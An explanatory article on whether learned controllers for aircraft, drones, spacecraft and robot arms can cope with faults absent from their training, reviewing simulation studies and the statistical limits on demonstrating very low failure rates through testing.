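# Can learned controllers be trusted with rare failures nobody anticipated?

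## What a learned controller is and what makes a failure unanticipated

A controller is whatever reads a machine's state and chooses its next action, whether many times a second or over minutes. Autopilots and human pilots are both controllers. A learned controller is a program whose rule for choosing actions was learned from data or practice rather than written by an engineer. Researchers have built learned controllers for aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robot arms, and the good ones perform well in the conditions they trained for. It is much less clear how they respond to a failure that neither their training nor their designers allowed for. Loss of control in flight accounted for 61% of casualties in commercial aviation accidents between 2009 and 2018, and *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) cites this figure as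 a reason to want controllers that tolerate faults.

### The control loop

Cruise control in a car has all the parts of a control loop. A sensor reads the speed, say 97 km/h. The program compares it with the 100 km/h that the driver set and opens the throttle a little. The car speeds up, the sensor reads 98, and the loop runs again. The program has no representation of the hill that slowed the car and doesn't need one, because it responds to the shortfall in speed. Engineers call this feedback, and it gives any controller, learned or hand-written, some tolerance of things nobody planned for, such as a headwind or a soft tyre. That tolerance ends when a fault breaks the link between action and effect, for example when opening the throttle no longer speeds the car up.

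An aircraft controller runs the same loop with more quantities. Dally and van Kampen's controller for a simulated Cessna Citation business jet acts 100 times a second. The part that holds the jet's attitude takes in nine numbers (the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, three rates of rotation, and the current commands to elevator, ailerons and rudder) and puts out three small changes to those commands. A conventional autopilot instead switches among several simple controllers, each of which engineers have tuned for one known flight condition. That works as long as the aircraft responds as it did during tuning.

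### How a controller learns, and whether it stops

Engineers can build a learned controller by imitation. They record what a skilled operator, such as a pilot, did in many situations and fit a neural network, a large formula with thousands of adjustable weights, so that similar readings produce similar actions. Recordings of good flying contain few emergencies, so a controller trained on them has seen few examples of what to do in one.

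Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to favour actions that score better. Early attempts crash, so the practice is nearly always done in simulation. Dally and van Kampen's attitude controller practised for 500 episodes of 20 seconds, a million steps in all, on a fault-free aircraft that started each time at the same altitude and speed. Engineers can simulate a failure as often as they like, but only if they can write it into the simulator's equations. To test the loss of part of the tail, Dally and van Kampen later cut the coefficients for elevator effectiveness and pitch damping by 70%, but real damage may have other effects as well.

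In the remaining approach, the controller keeps learning while it operates. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes an example that NASA flew on a modified F-15 fighter. The flight computer works out how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick and measures the error between that and the actual response. A neural network adds a correction to the command. During flight, each of the network's weights changes at a rate that depends on the error and on the input the weight multiplies, while another term keeps the weights from growing without limit. Learning pauses when the error is below a certain size, so that the network does not start correcting a healthy aircraft.

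For a regulator, the important distinction is between controllers that are frozen, meaning they stop learning before they enter service, and controllers that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, calls them "learned AI" and "learning AI". Engineers can test and approve a frozen controller once, then do so again for each update. A controller that keeps changing has no fixed version to approve, so the safety case has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic. The FAA worries that such a system may adapt in ways that make it worse. But a frozen controller can't learn from a new fault, so it has only feedback and its earlier training to draw on.

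Many designs sit between the two. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, froze their controller for a small uncrewed aircraft but fed it a continually updated description of the fault. Six numbers record whether the right aileron, the left aileron and the rudder are stuck and, if so, where. In their better versions, a second network uses those numbers to adjust the first, so the controller's behaviour changes with the fault even though its training ended long before. This is adaptation, a change of behaviour during operation in response to what the controller observes, but it depends on a fault description that the designers built, which cannot represent a jammed elevator. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) also leaves the learned controller frozen, but adds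 a separate correction that adapts after the fault. Flight engineers had terms for this choice before learned controllers existed. As *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) explains, passive fault tolerance means using one design robust enough to withstand faults without detecting them, and active fault tolerance means detecting the fault and reconfiguring.

### Faults and the training distribution

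A fault is a change in the machine, its sensors or its surroundings that makes normal control work badly or not at all. The NASA team simulated a jam in one of the F-15's two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that supply most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one stuck, a pull on the stick produces half the expected pitching force and also a strong roll. The same action in the same situation now has a different result, so a rule learned from the old results is out of date.

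The training distribution is the range of situations a controller met in training and how often it met each. A situation outside that range is called out of distribution, though Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed precise meaning for the term. They separate two problems that often share the name. The first is distribution shift, in which the world that produces the data changes. A drone whose vision system learned from daytime pictures may fly at night, or its motors may wear until its learned model of its own motion becomes dangerously wrong. The second can occur even when the world stays the same, because a controller learns from a finite sample and can do badly on inputs that were always possible but rarely came up.

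A fault that strikes one flight in 100,000 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing even once in 500 training episodes if faults occur at their natural rate. Engineers therefore add faults to training deliberately, far more often than they occur in real flights, but they must first identify those faults. A simulator can make any identified fault common, so the harder problem is faults that nobody identified.

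### Four levels of novelty

Faults can lie nearer to training or further from it, and a result for a near one says little about a far one. Four levels cover most of the published experiments:

1. An untried value inside the trained range. Marquis and Farhood trained their controller on surfaces stuck at the centre or at 25% or 50% of full travel to either side. They then tested it at 12.5% and 37.5% as well.
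2. A value beyond the trained range, such as a rudder stuck at 80%. Marquis and Farhood kept jams beyond 50% out of training because some may be unflyable. If one aileron sticks at its limit, the other may have to deflect so far to balance it that too little control remains for gusts.
3. A new kind of fault. The same controller, which had trained only on surfaces that stick and stay put, faced "flutter", in which a surface moves to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second for up to ten seconds.
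4. A fault that removes the usual means of control, as when United Airlines Flight 232 lost all three hydraulic systems in 1989 and its crew steered with engine thrust, which the US National Transportation Safety Board recounts in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990).

The levels measure distance from training, not difficulty. A gentle flutter around the neutral position may be easier to fly than a hard jam at the limit. The borders between levels also depend on how one describes the fault. Marquis and Farhood count the in-between jams as in distribution, although the controller had not trained on them. At most instants, a fluttering surface is in a position where a jammed one might have been, but its movement is new. Some tests combine two kinds of novelty. *CAPABLE* (2026) trained a robot-arm controller only on locks at four of the arm's joints, then tested it on a fifth joint, first with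 a lock and then with five other faults, including extra friction and weakened motors.

### Unanticipated by whom?

Whether something is new depends on what the observer already knows. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program whose model of the world limits missiles to a range of 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is strictly a novelty to that program, but an ordinary missile to any soldier. Researchers in this field tend to define novelty relative to the program. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines it as any element of the environment that was absent from the program's earlier training. But a fault that is new to the controller can be familiar to the designer, who left it out of training to save time or to keep it for a test,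 or it can be new to everyone.

A Boeing 777 had a failure of the last sort on its approach to London Heathrow on 17 January 2008. At 720 feet the autothrottle commanded more power, but the right engine lost thrust. Seven seconds later the left engine did the same, and the aircraft came down about 330 metres short of the runway. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded in *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010) that ice had built up in the fuel system, come loose and restricted the flow of fuel, most likely at the heat exchanger on each engine. The heat exchanger had passed certification, but the rules did not account for such a blockage because the risk was "unrecognised at that time", according to the AAIB's *Interim Report 2 G YMMM*. The same report notes that, to the investigators' knowledge, nobody had previously proposed the tests they ran after the accident.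 Research in the 1950s had already found that ice forms in fuel systems, as The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing* reported, but it had not identified the risk of the ice suddenly coming loose.

The case did not involve a learned controller, but it shows why evidence on this subject is so hard to get. A tester has to anticipate a fault in order to test it, so test results are direct evidence only about faults that people can imagine and reproduce. Dally and van Kampen froze a controller that had flown only a healthy jet and tested it on six failures, including a jammed rudder, icing and cargo that slides to the back. All six were new to the controller, but Dally and van Kampen already knew about them, and any flight engineer would have thought of most of them.

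Such tests are still informative, especially when different people build the controller and test it. A builder who knows the test can tune for it without meaning to cheat. When an early version of their network handled the jammed stabilator badly, Burken and colleagues wrote that more flights and simulation could have adjusted the settings for that fault, but that "a simulation should not be designed for a specific failure." SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally separated the two roles. Doctor and colleagues describe how one set of teams generated the novelties and another built the programs that had to cope with them, although the categories of novelty were common to the whole programme. The closest an experiment can get to an unforeseen failure is therefore a fault that is new to the controller and its builder but known to the tester.

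A learned controller may respond in an unforeseen way even to a familiar fault, so learning adds a second source of unanticipated failures. Aviation engineers ordinarily go through a system part by part and write down how each part can fail and what follows. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be "identifiable", since nobody can trace thousands of weights back to a requirement.

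### What "trusted" can mean

The FAA's roadmap uses the term "safety assurance" instead of "trust" in AI. The term means enough justification that the risks are acceptable, and the roadmap puts the responsibility on the designer. The word "trust" is hard to do without, but people who argue over whether a learned controller can be trusted are often asking for different things.

Sinha and colleagues call provable safety guarantees "virtually unattainable" for autonomous systems unless one assumes limits on how the environment can behave, because engineers cannot list everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned parts. Some faults also leave no action that would save the aircraft, whoever is flying, so no controller can be guaranteed to survive every fault. Where proofs do exist, they may not cover every kind of failure. The method behind the F-15's network came with a proof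 that the tracking error stays within bounds, but the early version still tended to set off oscillations between pilot and aircraft when the stabilator jammed.

A regulator is more likely to ask that the controller fail less often than some stated rate. The acceptable rate depends on the use, and the FAA is strictest with scheduled passenger flights and less strict with experimental aircraft and small drones. A calculated rate leaves out any failure the analysts did not think of. After the crash of Flight 232, a safety expert told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fear of Flying*, that design engineers put the loss of all three hydraulic systems at "something like once every 300 years". The expert did not say whether those were the years of one aircraft or of a fleet. The crew had no checklist for losing all three systems, according to *30 Years Ago Today* (2019), by the pilots' union ALPA.

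The third demand is that the controller do better than whatever would otherwise be in charge, such as a conventional autopilot, a human pilot or a simple emergency routine. A controller can do this without any guarantee that it will stay stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) reports simulations in which fully learned controllers coped better than the baseline controller when the flap motors responded more slowly than in training, but it could not guarantee the range over which the learned controllers stay stable. The baseline held up better when the craft's inertia was altered instead. So a controller can outperform the alternative on one fault but not another, and even one that does better on both can still fail too often to carry passengers. Whether learned controllers can be trusted may well depend on which of the three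 demands one makes.

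## How performance changes from trained faults to new ones

In published experiments, some learned controllers handled new faults almost as well as the ones they had trained on, while others failed almost completely. One simulated aircraft held its path about as well with a fluttering aileron as with a jammed one, although its controller had trained only on jams. Racing drones that had mastered one course crashed on nearly every other course. On some new faults, a learned controller outperformed the conventional one. Much of this variation comes from how the controllers learn.

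### Why training leaves a gap

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn a high average score over the situations it practises in. If p(f) is how often fault f comes up in training and R(f) is the score the controller earns when it does, training pushes up the sum of p(f) × R(f) over all faults. A fault that never comes up has p(f) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so training does not penalise the controller for handling it badly. The controller's response to that fault is a side effect of what it learned about other faults.

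Engineers can include more faults in training. The usual method, domain randomisation, changes the machine's mass, motor strength or other properties from one practice run to the next. The benefit is uneven, even for the kinds of faults covered in training. In the simulations reported in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, a humanoid robot with weakened motors scored about 42% higher if its controller had trained with faults, but a two-legged runner scored about 14% lower, and scores varied widely between runs. When a fault outside the training range occurred partway through operation, the performance of the fault-trained controllers collapsed.

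In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested drone-racing controllers on tracks they had not trained on. Controllers trained on a single track had a success rate of 0.0%. They had in effect memorised one trajectory, and even adding a gate along the path the drone was already flying made it crash. A controller trained on a changing set of tracks succeeded in 69.8% of cases, but its lap times were about 15% slower than those of single-track controllers on their own tracks. An unfamiliar track is a new task rather than a fault, but controllers fail on both because their training was too narrow.

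### A worked example with a fixed rule

Suppose a machine has one quantity to control, x, which is how many degrees its nose points away from where it should. Left alone, the error grows by 40% at each step. The controller pushes back with an action u, and b measures how strongly that push acts:

x(next) = 1.4x + bu

Suppose also that training produced the rule u = −1.4x. Substituting it gives x(next) = 1.4(1 − b)x, so each step multiplies the error by 1.4(1 − b). On a healthy machine, b is 1 and the error vanishes in one step. If training covered values of b from 0.5 to 1.5, the multiplier ranged from 0.7 to −0.7, so the error shrinks at every step throughout that range. A negative multiplier means the nose swings past its target to the other side. At b = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes 7, then 4.9, then 3.4.

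The table adds a second rule, u = −1.2x, for comparison. The error grows whenever the multiplier is above 1 or below −1.

| b | What it means physically | Multiplier with u = −1.4x | Multiplier with u = −1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy machine | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Control at half strength (edge of training) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | Control half as strong again (edge of training) | −0.7 | −0.4 |
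| 0.3 | Control has lost 70% of its effect | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | Control has lost three-quarters of its effect | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 1.8 | Control acts almost twice as strongly as designed | −1.12 | −0.76 |
| −0.5 | Control acts backwards, at half strength | 2.1 | 2.0 |

A broken control surface might reduce b to 0.25. The first rule then pushes in the right direction but too weakly, and the error grows by 5% a step. If the aircraft flies much faster than it did in training, b might rise to 1.8, and the rule overcorrects, so the nose swings wider with each step. If a mechanic has crossed two wires, b could be −0.5. Each correction then increases the error, which grows from 10 degrees to more than 90 in three steps.

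The two rules would perform almost equally well in training. If b is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, the average squared multiplier is 0.163 for the first rule and 0.160 for the second. But only the second rule recovers at b = 1.8, and only the first recovers at b = 0.3. A tester who didn't know the equation couldn't discover this from tests inside the trained range.

Training on a wider range of faults would help only up to a point. The error shrinks only if b times the gain (the number in the rule) lies between 0.4 and 2.4. That requires a gain above 1.6 at b = 0.25 and below about 1.33 at b = 1.8, so no amount of training can produce a single gain that works for both. A reversed control also needs a gain of the opposite sign. To cover all these cases, a controller must be given the value of b or infer it from how the machine responds.

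### Jammed and fluttering control surfaces

Marquis and Farhood tested whether using their second network to adjust the first for each fault works better than giving a single network the fault numbers as extra inputs. Each test set contained 1,000 simulated flights of a small aircraft in gusty wind.

Jams at untried positions inside the trained range, the first level of novelty, caused little trouble. Every controller stayed stable, and the average peak error was much the same wherever the surface had stuck. Flutter, a new kind of fault, separated the controllers sharply when it affected the rudder:

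| Controller | Average path error, jammed rudder | Average path error, fluttering rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Fault numbers as extra inputs | 4.29 m | 30.50 m |
| Second network, rank 8 | 3.39 m | 20.75 m |
| Second network, rank 64 | 3.52 m | 7.47 m |

The rank is how many separate adjustments the second network can make to each layer of the first. Rank 8 scored slightly better than rank 64 on jams, but its average error on flutter was nearly three times as large. The two rules in the worked example showed the same pattern, which here appears in a controller with tens of thousands of weights. Performance also did not change smoothly with rank, since a controller of rank 48 became unstable and strayed more than 150 metres from its path.

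The gap was much smaller for the ailerons. When the right aileron fluttered instead of jamming, the rank-64 controller's average error rose from 2.21 to 2.37 metres, and the simplest controller's rose from 3.62 to 4.30. Marquis and Farhood suspect this is partly because aileron faults came up twice as often in training, since an aircraft has two ailerons and one rudder.

The flutter test combines two kinds of novelty, the flutter itself and surface positions well beyond the trained range. The surface could move up to 20% of full travel either side of a centre that lay as far out as 50%, so it sometimes reached 70%. The test was lenient in other ways, because the flutter was brief and the controllers received accurate, continuous updates on the surface's position.

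### A drone with a weak rotor

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, gave their controller no description of the fault. One network condenses a record of recent commands and the drone's responses into six numbers, which a second network uses to fly the drone. Both networks stay fixed in flight, and only the six numbers change. In training, one of the four rotors had lost 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of its maximum thrust. The simulated tests used 100 random courses, with losses of up to 60%.

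| Controller | Success at 30% loss | Success at 45% loss | Success at 60% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a healthy drone only | 69% | 11% | 0% |
| Trained with randomised thrust loss | above 96% | above 96% | 31% |
| Estimates the fault in flight | near 100% | near 100% | above 70% |

Both fault-trained controllers handled a 45% thrust loss, a value inside the trained range that they had not been trained on. At 60%, just beyond the range, the controller trained with randomised losses failed on more than two-thirds of the courses. The controller that estimates the fault did far better but still failed on more than a fifth of them. Zhou and colleagues did not report a controller trained at 60%, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the fault being new and how much from the flight being harder. The drone could still hover at that loss. Its rotors together can lift 3.5 times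 its weight, so each needs about 29% of its full thrust to hover, and the weak one still had 40%.

It also mattered whether the new drone was heavier or lighter than the one used in training. In a separate test on a sharp turn, a controller trained only on a 550-gram drone could also fly drones of 440, 330 and 260 grams, though it flew the lightest ones more slowly than controllers trained at those weights. The controller trained at 260 grams crashed at 440 and 550. On this evidence, a designer who could train at only one weight would do better to choose the heavy drone.

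Zhou and colleagues also flew a real drone with an undersized propeller on one rotor. They tested three propellers, which cut that rotor's thrust by roughly 30%, 45% and 70%, and the drone completed two courses with each. The 70% loss was far outside the training range. But the drone took off with the small propeller already fitted, and a motion-capture system supplied its exact position, so the flights did not test a sudden rotor failure outdoors.

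### A spacecraft with slow flaps

The comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* is useful because the conventional controller was strong. Engineers had tuned it at 21 points along the planned descent, and between those points it adjusts its settings according to speed and air pressure. The learned controllers were trained on the same spacecraft with its mass, flaps and starting attitude fixed, then tested in simulation on changes that were not in their training.

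The fully learned controllers' advantage with slow flaps was clearest when the flaps' bandwidth, a measure of how quickly they follow commands, fell from its normal 30 radians per second to below 14. The conventional controller's performance dropped sharply in that range. The researchers suspect that trying random actions during training prepared the learned controllers for flaps that do not respond exactly as commanded.

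The learned controllers struggled with altered inertia mainly when the researchers rotated the craft's axes of inertia. They did even worse when the descent began at an attitude up to 10 degrees away from the one used in training.

In a hybrid version, the learned part could only scale the conventional controller's settings, between about half and double. The hybrid was almost as reliable as the conventional controller when the starting attitude changed. But with slow flaps, its typical performance was also close to the conventional controller's, so the limit removed the learned controller's advantage along with most of its risk.

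The researchers then varied mass, inertia, flap speed and starting attitude during training and tested the controllers on 100 random combinations. The conventional controller, still tuned for the planned descent, kept the craft within its angle limits in 79% of them. Three fully learned controllers did so in 98%, 99% and 100%. Their median error in angle of attack was about twice as large, at 0.10 to 0.12 degrees against 0.05, but the error they exceeded 2% of the time was below 0.9 degrees, against 2.96 for the conventional controller. Most of the test conditions lay inside the trained range. The exception seems to be flap speed, for which training used bandwidths of 25 to 30 and the tests went down to 12.

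### A business jet that trained only in normal flight

Dally and van Kampen's controller had an average tracking error of 2.64% of the range of the commanded values on a simulated jet with no failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Dally, 2021) describes how the controller responded to each of the six failures, all of which were of a kind new to it.

When the ailerons lost 70% of their effect, the controller more than doubled their deflection, and the jet rolled nearly as before. This fault corresponds to b = 0.3 in the worked example, where one rule barely worked and the other failed, but a business jet is far easier to control than that imaginary machine. The controller also commands changes in each surface's position instead of the position itself, so it can keep adding deflection as long as an error remains.

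The other failures reduced performance more. When the tail lost 70% of its effect, the controller quadrupled the elevator deflection, but the jet still lagged well behind the commanded climb. With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, the jet flew with a steady error of about 15 degrees in roll and 5 in pitch. When cargo slid to the back, the jet had trouble pitching down and descended late. Dally and van Kampen count all of these as successes because the jet stayed stable and completed the manoeuvre, which is a reasonable standard for surviving an emergency but a loose one for flying accurately.

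Dally also trained a separate controller on each failure, which allows a rare direct comparison between controllers trained on a fault and one that was not. Training on the fault helped with the jammed rudder and mostly helped with the shifted cargo. The controller trained on icing did worse, apparently because a damaged aircraft is harder to learn on. The controller trained with the elevator limited to 2.5 degrees either way also did worse, although it had to begin its climb with the fault already present. Each comparison rests on one simulated flight, so the differences are suggestive at best.

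Training was unreliable, with only 7 of 27 runs producing a controller that met Dally's standard in normal flight. The failure tests used a controller chosen because it performed well in normal flight. Other controllers that met the same standard might have responded differently to the failures.

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Gavra and van Kampen, 2024) provides some evidence that controllers with similar training scores can perform differently under new faults. Gavra and van Kampen trained one set of controllers for a jet by ordinary reinforcement learning and another by also evolving a population of 50 networks, keeping and recombining the best. The two methods reached similar scores in training. When the ailerons could move only 1 degree either way, the evolved controller's error was 45% lower. It had learned gentle commands that stayed within the new limit, while the ordinary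 controller made large, rapid movements that kept reaching it. The ordinary controller did slightly better with a jammed rudder, and its error rose less in the thin air at 10,000 metres, by 31% compared with 60% for the evolved controller.

The evolved results probably overstate how well a controller would perform in flight, because Gavra and van Kampen appear to report the best member of the population for each fault. A pilot could not try out 50 controllers after a fault, and the researchers leave the problem of choosing one in flight to future work.

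### How new the new faults were

How new a fault is does not, on its own, predict much about how far performance will drop. Flutter was a new kind of fault, yet on the ailerons it barely reduced the best controllers' performance. One drone controller's success rate fell from 96% to 31% when the thrust loss was only 10 percentage points beyond its training. The fault's effect on the machine seems to matter more. Several controllers coped with a weak or slow control surface, since pushing harder or longer still works. A jammed rudder removes one means of control and leaves a constant disturbance, and every controller that flew the jet had trouble with it. Zongo and Li, in *Towards Intelligent Fault-Tolerant Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, found the same on the Delft jet model with a different learning method. Their most accurate controller kept its error at or below 2.7% in almost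 all conditions, but still had trouble with the jammed rudder.

Apart from the drone flights, all the fault results here come from simulation, where a failure is a change to a few numbers. Dally represented icing as a 30% cut in maximum lift and a fixed increase in drag. Real ice also builds up unevenly and can block sensors.

The researchers also chose the faults themselves. Gavra and van Kampen based their six on the earlier Delft list, and Zongo and Li took theirs from Gavra and van Kampen. Zongo and Li still kept the faults out of training, but they knew the test and other teams' scores on it before they started. None of these studies had outsiders choose the faults and hide them from the builders.

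## What failure-free operation proves about rare failures

The researchers in those experiments simulated only faults they had thought of. When engineers run a controller in real conditions and count its failures, faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as an ice blockage, can also occur. But even a long record without failures supports only a modest claim about the failure rate, and aviation requires rates so low that demonstrating them would take longer than any feasible test.

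### The 3/n bound

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, and what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−rn). A controller that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour test and a 5% chance of getting through a 3,000-hour test.

To turn a clean record into a claim, engineers look for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

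e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

After n hours without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n failures per hour. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. One failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) puts the requirement for flight-critical aircraft software at one failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one machine.

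*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability depends on what one believed before the test.

### Testing many copies at once

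The obvious way to save time is to test many copies together. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much this would help. Their example was a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. That is about one failure in 10 billion hours, ten times stricter than the figure above. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure:

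| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that stops at the first failure is the shortest possible, but one failure is too few to estimate a rate accurately. Meeting the 3/n bound without a failure would take three times as long, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies. Even for a looser target of one failure per billion hours, it would take 10,000 copies 34 years. Butler and Finelli added that such systems cost so much that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

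They also considered running the tests faster than real time. A flight control system reads its inputs at least ten times a second, and the tester has to check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it. Computers have become much faster since then. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles. But simulated miles cannot replace hours of real operation, in which a fault that nobody wrote into the simulator might appear.

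### Why counting repairs does not help

The failure rate usually falls each time engineers repair a bug found in testing. Reliability growth models extend that trend to predict the failure rate of the latest version, but they don't avoid the long test, because engineers must still find the rare bugs before they can repair them. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to data from six programs. In the first program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after one repair and 0.00077 after six. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters, so 23 repairs would bring the program below its target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. But the 23rd bug would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the predicted time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

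To push a system's failure rate below a target, engineers have to find bugs that cause failures only slightly more often than the target allows. Finding one such bug takes nearly as long as directly testing whether the system meets the target.

Data that Littlewood took from a study of large IBM systems suggest that many faults show up very rarely. About a third of the faults in those systems would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

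A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free hours since the repair. Under this rule, the count for a learned controller would return to zero after each retraining. The rule is arguably even more justified for learned controllers than for hand-written code, since retraining can change thousands of weights, while a code repair may change one line.

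Separate teams can also each write a version of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in 10,000 hours would almost never fail together. Littlewood reports experiments in which versions failed together more often than independence would predict, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for everyone. Learned controllers trained in the same simulator would presumably also tend to fail together, since none of them would have encountered what the simulator left out.

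### Littlewood and Strigini's version

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli, also in 1993. As Littlewood later summarised their result, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same number again. In the simplest version of the argument, every failure rate is equally plausible at the start. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is then t/(t + s), which is one-half when s equals t. A system needs 990 failure-free hours to have a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight. To reduce the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, it needs 10 billion failure-free hours, the same figure as in Butler and Finelli's example.

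Testing is practical for less strict targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain acts only when a shutdown is needed, so engineers measure its reliability by how often it fails on these demands. Littlewood calculates that about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, and engineers ran a test of that length. But the mix of demands in the test differed from the mix the reactor would produce, and the experts who weighed all the evidence accepted a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands.

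Some software is small enough to test almost completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system that checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. Within a day, 32 cores could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags. The jet controller that Dally and van Kampen trained takes in nine numbers. If each had only 256 possible values, the same 32 cores would need about 15 billion years to try every combination, and that would cover only single moments of flight, not sequences of them. Ashmore accepts that the equivalent test for real-time software would last 4.61 million hours, which he considers barely plausible.

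These arguments concern what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. Littlewood points out that some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable after years of use.

### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/n bound uses only the test record. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as simulations or a proof that some simple part of the design is correct, and Bayesian methods let them combine it with the test record. They express their beliefs before the test as probabilities and update them as failure-free hours accumulate. But an assessor has to specify a complete set of probabilities and may build in assumptions that no evidence supports. With few or no failures to correct them, those assumptions can determine the result.

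Zhao and colleagues reduce this danger by asking the assessor to specify less. For a driverless car, the assessor sets an engineering goal (a failure rate well below the one the test must demonstrate) and states how confident they are that the car already meets it. The method then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits those statements.

When the record is clean, the least favourable case has just two possibilities. Either the car's failure rate equals the goal, ε, or it lies just above the rate to be demonstrated, p. If θ is the assessor's confidence in the first possibility, the odds in its favour start at θ/(1 − θ) and grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n) over n failure-free miles. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

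n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Suppose p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate for human drivers in 2013, and the goal is a hundredth of that. The 3/n bound requires 275 million miles without a death. The Bayesian requirement depends heavily on where the assessor starts:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
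| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who is already confident in the controller needs about a quarter of the miles that the 3/n bound requires, while a doubtful one needs considerably more than the bound. For example, an aircraft controller might have a target of one failure per billion hours and a design goal of a failure rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the controller meets the goal needs about 755 million hours of testing instead of 3 billion. That is still far too long, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain beyond practical testing.

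The method is therefore useful only if the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on verification of simple safety subsystems (such as one that stops the car), and on how often similarly verified systems turned out to be sound in the past. All three are weaker evidence about unanticipated faults, because simulation and verification cover faults that somebody specified, and learned controllers have too short a history to show how often confidence in them was deserved.

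Littlewood describes pairing a complex primary system with a simple backup, which might make a strong claim easier to support. If the primary fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. The calculation assumes that a flaw in the backup does not make the primary more likely to fail. It also counts only departures from the specification as flaws. A proof can show that the backup meets its specification, but an unanticipated fault is by definition missing from the specification.

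The Bayesian calculation for a failure-free record also assumes a constant failure rate and independent outcomes from mile to mile. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) warns that small departures from independence can change the result significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such departures and applies the method to driverless cars. In its calculations, consecutive failures require more testing than the same number of scattered failures. Salako and Muhammad add that starting assumptions that are pessimistic about a car's failure rate may not be the most pessimistic about its chance of completing the next million miles.

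### Why unanticipated faults are worse than rare ones

If a controller fails half the time when a certain sensor freezes, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten simulated freezes, however rarely that sensor freezes in service. Engineers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so they can only wait for it to happen.

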